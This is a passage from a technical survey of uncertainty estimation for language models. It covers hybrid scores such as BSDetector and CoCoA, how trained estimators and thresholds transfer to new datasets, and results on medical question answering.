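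## Combining several uncertainty signals

Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probability gave a better AUROC than either signal alone. *Hybrid methods* often improve AUROC too by combining signals from a single model, such as the likelihood of its answer, the agreement between its samples and its own judgement of the answer. The gain depends on whether the signals fail on the same questions.

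### When a second score helps

Suppose two scores each separate wrong answers from right ones by d standard deviations, with roughly normal noise. Each then has an AUROC of Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise in the two scores has correlation ρ, their average separates the answers by

d × √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

With d = 1, each score alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging the two scores raises this to 0.84 if their noise is independent and to 0.79 if the noise has a correlation of 0.5, but leaves it at 0.76 if the correlation is 1. If one of the two scores is pure noise, averaging lowers the AUROC from the other score's 0.76 to 0.69.

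Likelihood and agreement are unlikely to be fully independent, since both can miss a falsehood that the model learned in training.

### BSDetector's weighted sum

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, proposed BSDetector for models that return only text. To measure agreement, it draws five more answers at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Each sample is compared with the original answer:

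similarity = 0.8 × (1 − probability of contradiction) + 0.2 × (1 if the answers are identical, otherwise 0)

The average of the five similarities is the agreement. For the self-check, the model gets two follow-up questions and replies that its answer is correct (1), incorrect (0) or that it isn't sure (0.5). Chen and Mueller chose these options because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always gave more than 90. The final score is

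confidence = 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-check

Suppose answer A has an agreement of 0.8 and a self-check of 0, and answer B has an agreement of 0.4 and a self-check of 1. BSDetector puts a weight of 0.70 on agreement and 0.30 on the self-check, so A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.58. With weights of 0.72 and 0.28, A would score higher, with 0.576 against 0.568.

Which answer deserves more trust depends on how well the model judges its own answers to that kind of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo's self-check had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K, which is a reason to take its rejection of A seriously for similar questions. On CommonsenseQA the AUROC was 0.51, so A's higher agreement should count for more there. With the fixed weights, a rise of 0.3 in agreement adds as much to the combined score as a rise of 0.7 in the self-check, whatever the kind of question.

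Chen and Mueller advise raising the 0.7 weight the more one trusts the self-check. But their formula multiplies agreement by this weight, so one should lower it as trust in the self-check grows.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Dataset | Plain sampling | Self-check | BSDetector without the reasoning prompt | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
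| SVAMP | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

BSDetector beats both simpler scores on every dataset, but combining the signals may not explain all of the improvement. Plain sampling lacks the reasoning prompt and the test for identical answers, so it is weaker than BSDetector's own measure of agreement. Without the reasoning prompt, BSDetector is barely better than the self-check on GSM8K.

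The prompt may help by improving the samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original answers to GSM8K were right only 47% of the time, and samples with written reasoning were probably right more often. Measuring agreement would then mean comparing a quick answer with more careful ones, much as using a stronger surrogate does.

Chen and Mueller don't report the complete agreement score on its own, so their results can't isolate what the self-check adds.

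The weights inside the similarity formula don't suit every task either. Replacing the formula with plain word overlap raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86 on CommonsenseQA but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.65 on TriviaQA. CommonsenseQA's options are short and fixed, which suits word matching. Chen and Mueller also warn that NLI models can be unreliable on single words.

### CoCoA's product

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two scores instead of adding them. They start from *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule from machine translation that chooses the output with the lowest average loss against the other outputs the model might have produced:

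risk(y) = Σ P(y′) × loss(y, y′)

If the loss is the zero-one score, the risk is 1 − P(y), as in Aichberger and colleagues' derivation. If the loss is 1 − s(y, y′), where s is similarity, the risk is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the model's other answers, which a few samples can estimate. CoCoA uses the loss u(y) × (1 − s(y, y′)), where u(y) is an uncertainty score from the answer's own token probabilities, such as −ln P(y). Since u(y) doesn't depend on y′, it moves outside the sum:

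CoCoA = u(y) × average of (1 − s(y, yₖ)) over the samples yₖ

Suppose a right answer has a likelihood of 0.05 because of its unusual wording, and its average dissimilarity to the samples is also 0.05. A wrong answer has a likelihood of 0.30 and a dissimilarity of 0.60. Likelihood alone ranks the right answer as more uncertain, with a −ln P of 3.0 against 1.2. Multiplying −ln P by dissimilarity gives 0.15 for the right answer and 0.72 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer now ranks as more uncertain.

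The derivation starts from a loss that already contains the product, so it doesn't show that multiplying is the best choice. The same steps would lead to a sum if the loss were u(y) + 1 − s(y, y′), so the evidence for multiplying has to come from tests.

Vashurin and colleagues ran these tests on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, using the same seven datasets that LM-Polygraph used for whole answers. They measured similarity with a small model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The table gives PRR for answers from greedy decoding, up to 50% rejection and averaged over the three models.

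| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Dissimilarity to the samples | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| DegMat | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The product beat both of its components for every model and type of task. Its lead over the better component was about 0.10 in translation, 0.03 to 0.05 in summarisation and only 0.01 to 0.03 in question answering. On individual datasets, however, dissimilarity alone beat the product three times, on CoQA with Llama and Falcon and on TriviaQA with Llama. Without margins of error, the gains in question answering are weak evidence for combining the scores, but the gains in translation are much stronger evidence.

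Sequence likelihood is the better component for summaries here, although it failed on the same dataset in LM-Polygraph. The results probably differ because the summaries were scored differently. Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore to compare each summary with its source article, and Mistral's summaries averaged 0.80. In LM-Polygraph, a Mistral model of the same size averaged 0.07, so AlignScore probably compared its summaries with something else, such as the short reference summaries. If so, the low average doesn't show that the summaries were bad. Scoring against the article may also favour likelihood, because a sentence copied from the article is both well supported and highly probable.

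### What the ablations show

An *ablation* removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. An earlier version of *CoCoA* has detailed results for several variants. The next table shows PRR averaged over all 21 combinations of model and dataset. Dissimilarity alone averages 0.398.

| Score from token probabilities | Alone | Added to dissimilarity | Multiplied by dissimilarity |
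|---|---|---|---|
| −ln P of the whole answer | 0.406 | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| −ln P averaged per token | 0.395 | 0.461 | 0.462 |

Both kinds of product perform much better than either component, so combining the scores helped. Multiplying works better than adding only in the first row, though Vashurin and colleagues conclude that it is the better method. The likely reason is that the two scores in that row differ in scale. A 30-token translation can easily have a −ln P of 15, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the sum ranks answers almost exactly as likelihood does. Averaging −ln P per token gives the two scores similar ranges, and the sum then performs as well as the product.

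Multiplication avoids this problem because making one score ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and leaves the order unchanged. But other changes of scale can still change the ranking. Used alone, 1 − P and −ln P rank answers identically. For a long text, however, 1 − P is almost exactly 1, so multiplying dissimilarity by it changes almost nothing. On summaries from Llama, the PRR of the product fell from 0.38 with −ln P to 0.03 with 1 − P, about the same as dissimilarity alone. Vashurin and colleagues write that the choice between logarithms and probabilities has little effect, which is true for the per-token version but not for the likelihood of a whole summary.

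Another variant replaces the answer's dissimilarity to the samples with the average dissimilarity between all pairs of samples, which is close to multiplying by DegMat. With −ln P, this lowered mean PRR from 0.471 to 0.459. Comparing the samples with the answer being scored therefore helps, but averaging over all pairs keeps most of the gain.

Combining a good signal with a bad one can also give worse results than using the good signal alone. Vashurin and colleagues repeated the tests with the most probable of several sampled answers in place of the greedy answer. These are the PRRs on GSM8K.

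| Model | Dissimilarity alone | Multiplied by −ln P | Multiplied by −ln P per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Choosing the most probable sample probably favours very short outputs that skip the working. Falcon's accuracy on GSM8K was 78% with greedy decoding, 31% for a random sample and 21% for the most probable one. A short wrong output can have a high likelihood, which makes −ln P misleading, but averaging per token removes the advantage of being short. The values near 1 are also less impressive than they look, because recognising these short outputs is easier than finding a mistake in a full solution.

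Agreement has its own weakness on short answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) point out that random sampling often produces duplicates of short answers and that the scores vary noticeably between runs. If every sample matches the answer, dissimilarity is zero, and so is the product, however improbable the answer was. On MMLU, where answers are single letters, the sum with −ln P was ahead of the product by 0.004 to 0.017 on all three models. That sum is close to likelihood alone, so multiplying by dissimilarity seems to have added little on this dataset.

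*CoCoA Light* avoids sampling at inference time by using a small network to predict the dissimilarity from the language model's hidden states. Training this network requires samples for a set of example questions, but no correctness labels. Replacing the sampled dissimilarity with the predicted one lowered the mean PRR of the product with −ln P only slightly, from 0.471 to 0.461.

All these results come from base models and from the group that proposed the method. Instruction tuning can push token probabilities close to 1, which may make the likelihood component less useful.

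### DiNCo and HUQ

DiNCo, short for *distractor-normalised coherence*, corrects a model's stated confidence before combining it with the agreement between samples. It has the model generate rival answers and state a confidence for each one separately. In its simplest form, the correction is

normalised confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in the answer and its rivals

If a model states 0.9 for its answer and 0.8 and 0.7 for two rivals, the normalised confidence is 0.9/2.4, or 0.38. If the rivals get 0.10 and 0.05, it is 0.86. Normalising therefore lowers the confidence of a model that accepts whatever answer the prompt proposes. VPD makes a similar comparison within one reply, where the numbers must add up to 1, while in DiNCo the model rates each candidate separately.

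The rival answers must be incompatible with the original answer. If the original scores 0.9 and a paraphrase of it also scores 0.9, dividing by the total lowers the confidence to 0.5, even though both scores support the same meaning. The software therefore needs a reliable way to recognise paraphrases, as semantic entropy does when it groups answers by meaning.

HUQ puts an answer's token-probability score and density-based score on the same scale by ranking each against the scores of a set of training examples. It uses the token-probability rank for inputs that resemble those examples and a weighted average of the two ranks for less familiar inputs. For example, if an entropy of 2.1 is higher than 80% of the examples and a Mahalanobis distance of 900 is higher than 30%, the ranks are 0.8 and 0.3, and equal weights give an average of 0.55.

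Ranks make the scores comparable but discard the size of the differences. If the largest distance among the examples is 1,000, distances of 1,100 and 100,000 get the same rank. HUQ also needs thresholds for what counts as familiar and a weight for the average. In LM-Polygraph's question-answering tests, HUQ clearly beat perplexity only on GSM8K, the one dataset where the distance was informative.

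### Weights fitted on marked answers

Fixed weights need no labelled data, but they can't adapt when a component works well for one model and fails for another. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that can fit the weights instead. Its confidence score is a weighted average of any chosen components, including agreement between samples, token probabilities and ratings from other language models. By default it uses BSDetector's three components, with weights of 0.56 for the absence of contradiction, 0.14 for identical answers and 0.30 for the self-check.

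To fit new weights, the user supplies questions with ideal answers. The language model answers the questions, a grader marks the results, and the software searches for the weights that give the best AUROC or the best F1 at a cut-off. AUROC is the better target for ranking answers, and F1 for deciding whether to accept or reject each one. If the user doesn't supply a grader, the model that wrote the answers also marks them against the ideal answers. Its marking mistakes could then affect the weights, especially if one of the components is the same model's rating of its own answers.

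Bouchard and colleagues don't say how many marked answers are needed to fit the weights, but margins of error give a rough idea. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about ±0.06. Two sets of weights tested on the same answers share much of this error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their AUROCs has a margin of about ±0.03. A few hundred marked answers can therefore show that a component is useless, but not whether a weight of 0.70 is better than 0.72. Ten times as many would reduce the margin to about ±0.01. A model that is right 90% of the time must answer about 1,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers.

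Weights that work well for one task can also work poorly for another. The AUROCs in the table are rough estimates, not test results, calculated from Chen and Mueller's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with plain sampling as the measure of agreement. The calculation assumes that the two components have independent normal noise of equal size.

| Weights for agreement and self-check | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
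|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.70, best for GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 and 0.30, as in BSDetector | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.93 and 0.07, best for CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Weights fitted on GSM8K score 0.07 higher than the fixed weights on that task but 0.04 lower on CommonsenseQA, where the self-check that gets most of the weight is no better than guessing. The fixed weights are a reasonable compromise between the two tasks, although on GSM8K they do worse than the self-check alone, which scored 0.83. Someone who expects both kinds of question would need marked answers from both, and possibly separate weights for each.

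## Trained estimators when the questions change

Trained estimators are more likely to fail on a new kind of question than a weighted average of three signals. A logistic regression on a hidden state fits one weight for each of several thousand numbers. If most of the model's mistakes in the regression's training data were on questions about sport, some of these weights may only detect that a question is about sport, which doesn't help predict mistakes on chemistry questions.

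A *transfer test* fits an estimator on one dataset and tests it on another to measure how much performance drops when the questions change. Suppose that on dataset B, an estimator fitted on B has an AUROC of 0.80, one fitted on dataset A has 0.70, and sequence likelihood, which needs no marked answers, has 0.72. Fitting on A instead of B then lowered AUROC by 0.10, and training on A gave no benefit over sequence likelihood. Comparing the AUROC of the estimator fitted on A across the two datasets would be less informative, because errors may just be harder to detect on B.

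In an early test of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without looking at any particular answer. The predictions carried over partly to new tasks, but their calibration suffered. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They reported that fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat untrained baselines, and that the results generalised well.

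A new dataset can differ from the old one in topic, answer format and task, and an estimator may also have to score a different model. Later studies let us examine some of these changes separately.

### New topics, same kind of text

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, changed little except the topic. They trained an *uncertainty head*, a small network that uses signals from inside a language model, without altering the model, to estimate how likely each claim in a text is to be false. For each token, the head receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights to the few tokens before it, which record how much the model's computation draws on each of them.

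Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head on biographies written by Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o to mark the claims. Marking the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100 per model. They then tested the head on biographies of other people and on texts about seven other topics, such as cities, films and inventions.

They measured ranking with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. Random flagging gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims, so this baseline changes with the topic. The last column below averages the seven topics.

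| Score | Learned from biographies | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | No | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Sequence likelihood of the claim | No | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| CCP | No | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Lookback Lens | Yes | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Factoscope | Yes | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty head | Yes | 0.66 | 0.44 |

SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes hidden states as input. Factoscope adds information on how the model's top-ranked tokens change from layer to layer. Lookback Lens is a logistic regression on how the model's attention is divided between the prompt and the text it has generated.

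On the new topics, PR-AUC fell by 0.22 for both the uncertainty head and CCP, which was not trained on the biographies. The head led CCP by 0.16 on biographies and 0.17 on the new topics, so the fall probably comes from the new topics themselves, where fewer claims were false. The other three trained estimators also stayed ahead of CCP on average, though SAPLMA was behind it on inventions.

A head trained on the test topic itself might still do better, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The texts were also all encyclopedia-style accounts of well-known subjects. GPT-4o marked the claims in every text, so the head could have learned some of the patterns in GPT-4o's marking along with the signs of real errors.

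A change of language hurt the trained estimators more. Shelmanov and colleagues trained a second head on English biographies generated by Gemma 2 9B and also tested it in other languages. Its lead over CCP fell from 0.15 in English to 0.13 in German, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.09 in Russian. SAPLMA and Factoscope were slightly ahead of CCP in English but 0.11 and 0.09 behind it in Chinese.

Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the weakness of these two methods to hidden states, which contain a lot of information about a text's topic. Networks that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes over the training data, while some that used attention had not overfit after ten. Adding hidden states to the head's inputs also lowered its PR-AUC on held-out biographies from 0.64 to 0.59. These results show overfitting within one topic, which could plausibly cause poor transfer to other topics,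 but they don't test transfer.

### New tasks and answer formats

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested a new kind of density-based score under a much larger change in questions. Density-based scores had mostly failed in LM-Polygraph, where each text had a single embedding. The new method instead computes a distance for every token.

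The method collects the hidden states of tokens from good answers in the training data and finds their centre and covariance at each layer of the model. For each token in a new answer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from that centre and subtracts the token's distance from the centre of general background text. It then averages over tokens to get one number per layer, reduces these numbers to ten, and fits a linear regression that predicts the quality of the answer. One version adds sequence likelihood to the regression, and another combines the regression's output with sequence likelihood through HUQ.

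On MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers, and on TruthfulQA, training only on tokens from good answers raised PRR substantially, by 0.2 to 0.3, compared with using tokens from all answers. The centre then represents what the model's states look like when it answers well, rather than across the dataset as a whole.

To test transfer, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 examples from each of ten datasets and tested on an eleventh. They did this for five test datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows PRR, first with training on the same dataset and then with training on the other ten. Quality is measured by accuracy for MMLU and by AlignScore for the rest. SamSum is a set of chat conversations to summarise.

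| Score | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.09 | 0.48 / −0.10 | 0.36 / 0.04 |
| Distances and likelihood, regression | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Distances and likelihood, HUQ | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
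| Sequence likelihood, no training | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| DegMat, no training | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

SAPLMA lost almost all its ranking ability. Factoscope's PRR dropped from 0.73 to 0.07 on MMLU but rose from 0.32 to 0.42 on SciQ. The regression on distances and likelihood lost about a quarter of its average PRR. It still scored higher than sequence likelihood on average, but lower on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA.

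HUQ's average hardly changed. But on SamSum, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, its PRR after transfer was within about 0.01 of sequence likelihood's, which suggests it relied mainly on likelihood there. Most of its advantage in the average comes from MMLU. Without MMLU, the averages after transfer are 0.38 for HUQ, 0.36 for sequence likelihood and 0.33 for the regression.

The MMLU result is also odd, because HUQ did better after training on other datasets than after training on MMLU itself. The regression reached 0.82 when trained on MMLU, so the distances contained more useful information than HUQ used. A poor choice of HUQ's thresholds and weight in the same-dataset test could explain this. Vazhentsev and colleagues take HUQ's result on MMLU as a sign of broad generalisation, since none of the training datasets is multiple-choice, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

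The test changes topic, format and task together, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to any one of them. Training differs too, because in the transfer test every estimator learned to predict AlignScore, even for datasets scored by accuracy in the ordinary tests.

### Whether varied training data closes the gap

SAPLMA failed even though it was trained on ten different datasets. Varied training data may also create a new problem. Suppose the summaries in the training data have an average quality of 0.8 and the answers to hard questions average 0.3. An estimator can then predict quality fairly well just by distinguishing summaries from answers. On a test set that contains only summaries, it would predict about 0.8 every time and could not rank them by quality.

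Shelmanov and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helps by retraining the uncertainty head on biographies plus every other topic except the one they were testing. The average PR-AUC on the seven topics rose from 0.444 to 0.450, and the largest gain on any topic was 0.02, for historical events. The researchers expect more and better-varied data to bring further improvement, but gains this small could be noise.

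Which estimators keep their ranking ability therefore depends on how much the questions change. When only the topic changed, all four estimators in Shelmanov and colleagues' test still beat CCP on average. When the task changed too, SAPLMA became nearly useless, the regression on distances kept about three quarters of its PRR, and HUQ kept nearly all of its PRR, in large part because it also uses likelihood. SAPLMA's results are the best evidence that the task matters more than the topic because both studies tested it, although the models and some details of the method differed.

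Training on graded answers from the new task is a more reliable fix, and it may not take many. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, 200 to 500 examples from the target dataset worked almost as well as 2,000 to 5,000, except on SamSum and MedQUAD.

### Harder questions and other models

An estimator can also fail when the subject stays the same but the questions get harder. Language models make few mistakes on easy questions, which leaves an estimator little to learn from, but hard questions with reliable answers are expensive to produce. Hager and colleagues put the cost of building GPQA at around $120,000.

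They avoid this by fitting the estimator on a copy of the model that has been damaged so that it makes more mistakes, then applying the estimator to the original model. One way to damage the copy is to switch off random parts of its attention layers (dropout). Another is to reverse the usual training step on easy questions, so that the copy gets worse at them (unlearning).

The right amount of damage is difficult to choose without hard questions to test on. Hager and colleagues choose the amount that gives the widest spread of predicted confidences on the easy questions, since an estimator that predicts 0.95 for everything has learned little. Their estimators were clearly better calibrated on hard questions than estimators fitted on the undamaged model, with little loss on easy ones.

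The copy has to stay close to the original because hidden states vary widely between models with different training or architecture. Shelmanov and colleagues provide a separate uncertainty head for each model for the same reason. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an estimator that reads the hidden states of agents, meaning models that look up information over several steps before answering. They warn that it too may need refitting if the model changes.

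Shi and colleagues' estimator did well on the datasets it was trained on. On HotpotQA, after training on 512 questions, its AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3-8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, it reached 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best method that needed no training. These are useful gains, but Shi and colleagues do not report how the estimator performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

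Another part of their system, which revises an agent's answer as new evidence arrives, comes closer to a transfer test. Shi and colleagues trained it on maths questions from MMLU-Pro and tested it on maths questions from MMLU, where its AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3-8B and 0.72 with Mistral 7B. The subject stayed the same, and they trained no version on MMLU maths for comparison, so it is unknown how much the change of dataset affected AUROC.

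### Using short-answer scores on long texts

Scores that need no training can also be hard to apply to a new answer format. Most are designed for a question with a short answer, but a biography contains many claims without a separate question for each. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of applying the scores to such claims.

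Suppose a model answers "Who is George Orwell?" with a text that includes the claim "Orwell was born in 1903". The simplest approach scores the claim as if it were an answer to the original question. A second approach has the model write a question that the claim answers, such as "When was Orwell born?", and scores the claim as the answer to that question. A third has the model answer the new question and scores the new answer. If that answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

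The third approach usually worked best and the first worst. Asking five questions per claim and averaging the scores helped further. Part of the third approach's advantage may come from its matching step, which also tests whether two answers agree. The scores still ranked claims in long texts clearly less well than short answers to trivia questions.

### A threshold can fail when the ranking does not

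Even a score that ranks answers well needs a threshold before it can be used to reject them. Suppose that the scores of wrong answers are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 on TriviaQA, and between 0.3 and 0.7 on GSM8K. Rejecting answers that score above 0.58 catches 80% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA but only 30% on GSM8K. If the scores of right answers are also 0.2 lower on GSM8K, AUROC is the same on both datasets.

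Bakman and colleagues measured this problem for 19 scores. They chose thresholds on 500 marked answers from one dataset and applied them to 1,000 answers from another. Each threshold had a target recall, which is the share of wrong answers it was meant to catch. The *average recall error* is the average difference between the target recall and the share actually caught, over all targets from 0 to 1. The table shows this error for thresholds applied to TriviaQA. Each column names the answering model and the dataset used to choose the threshold.

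| Score | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| DegMat | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
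| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.289 |

Eccentricity is a sampling-based score that represents the samples as points in space and measures how far they lie from their centre. LARS is a trained estimator that takes the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities as input.

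When thresholds are chosen on TriviaQA itself, most recall errors are close to what random sampling alone would produce, which is about 0.03 on average if 30% of answers are wrong. Stated confidence is the main exception on Llama, probably because so many answers have the same stated confidence that no threshold comes close to most of the targets.

On Llama, thresholds from GSM8K were much worse for most scores, including those that need no training. DegMat's error rose from 0.04 to 0.17 and P(True)'s from 0.04 to 0.26. Bakman and colleagues conclude that only MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity kept the error low throughout. A version of eccentricity that scores each answer separately also stayed just below 0.10, and perplexity was only slightly above it.

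LARS and SAPLMA were trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K, so these results show how well their thresholds transfer, not how well they rank unfamiliar questions. Even so, LARS's scores were not on a common scale across the two datasets. When Bakman and colleagues applied a TriviaQA threshold to GPT-4o-mini's answers on GSM8K, LARS's error was 0.40, compared with 0.05 for MARS.

A score can have a low recall error without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. A random number between 0 and 1 would have almost no recall error after any change of dataset, because a threshold that flags 80% of wrong answers on one dataset would flag about 80% on any other. It would also flag about 80% of the right answers, which recall error doesn't measure.

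It therefore makes sense to set the threshold again whenever the questions change, even for a score that needed no training. Choosing it from 100 marked answers in the new dataset, 30 of them wrong, would give an average recall error of about 0.06. Every score in the table had a larger error when the threshold for Llama came from GSM8K.

### Typos, earlier conversation and confident prompts

A prompt can also change without changing the question it asks. Bakman and colleagues changed one or two characters in each question and found that most scores ranked answers about as well as before. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the prompt also did little harm, except to a score based on attention. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, adding earlier maths problems improved the scores based on token probabilities.

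Instructions to sound certain reduced performance more. For Llama 3 8B, the added prompt began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty." For GPT-4o-mini, Bakman and colleagues ran an automated search for the wording that most reduced the performance of perplexity, eccentricity and kernel language entropy. The scores' ranking ability fell on several datasets, most for token-probability scores on GPT-4o-mini. Scores that compare samples declined less, although the search had targeted two of them.

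Bakman and colleagues note that *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) found similar instability when questions were paraphrased or translated. Such changes can happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. For example, a company might tell its chatbot to give clear and confident answers as a matter of style, and a test of the same model without that instruction could overstate how well its uncertainty scores work.

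## Medicine and other expert fields

Most questions in the comparisons so far test general knowledge, school science or arithmetic. A few are medical, such as emrQA's questions about patient records, where Zhu and colleagues' single-answer score beat semantic entropy. Medicine needs its own tests because technical terms, gaps in a model's knowledge and questions with several acceptable answers could all change which score works best.

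The methods rank in mostly the same order on medical questions as on general ones. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter ranks answers much better than the model's stated confidence does. When the model writes out its answer, comparing several sampled answers works best, although these tests put likelihood-based methods at a disadvantage.

### Early results close to chance

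Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tested seven methods on Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The questions came from PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts), MedQA and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). Average AUROC ranged from 0.49 for word overlap between samples to 0.59 for Wu and colleagues' own method. Semantic entropy and ordinary entropy both averaged 0.53.

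Wu and colleagues' method has the model explain its answer and turn each step of the explanation into a question. The model answers each question twice, once from the question alone and once with the step also shown. The uncertainty score is the share of steps for which the two answers disagree.

Low accuracy is probably one reason for the poor results. The smaller model got only 34% of the MedMCQA questions right. Suppose it either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options. It then knows 12% of the answers and guesses another 22% correctly, so only 36% of its right answers reflect knowledge. Even a score that detected every guess could not separate correct guesses from wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.36 + 0.64/2, or 0.68.

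Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give better results, but four of the seven methods had a lower average AUROC at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

### The probability of an answer letter

Later models answer medical questions much more accurately. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and graded the replies against the official answers. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100.

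The last two columns of the table use the threshold on the letter's probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above the threshold | Right below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
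| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |

Letter probability performs better by at least 0.14 on every model. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, and 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones were above the threshold. A doctor who checked every answer below the threshold would read about 28% of the answers and see 87% of the mistakes.

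The best threshold for GPT-4o's letter probabilities rounds to 100%, so differences very close to 1 still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Müller and colleagues expected such differences to be mostly noise once instruction tuning had pushed the probabilities close to 1.

Bentegeac and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, including the fixed phrases and the confidence number. They call the inverse of this product perplexity, but it isn't averaged over tokens, so it ranks replies as sequence likelihood would. For Llama 3.1 70B, this measure had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer letter alone. The extra tokens seem to have added noise.

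Both letter probability and stated confidence were generally too high. Brier scores ranged from 0.09 (GPT-4o) to 0.35 (Gemma 2 9B) for letter probability, and from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.42 (Phi-3 Mini) for stated confidence.

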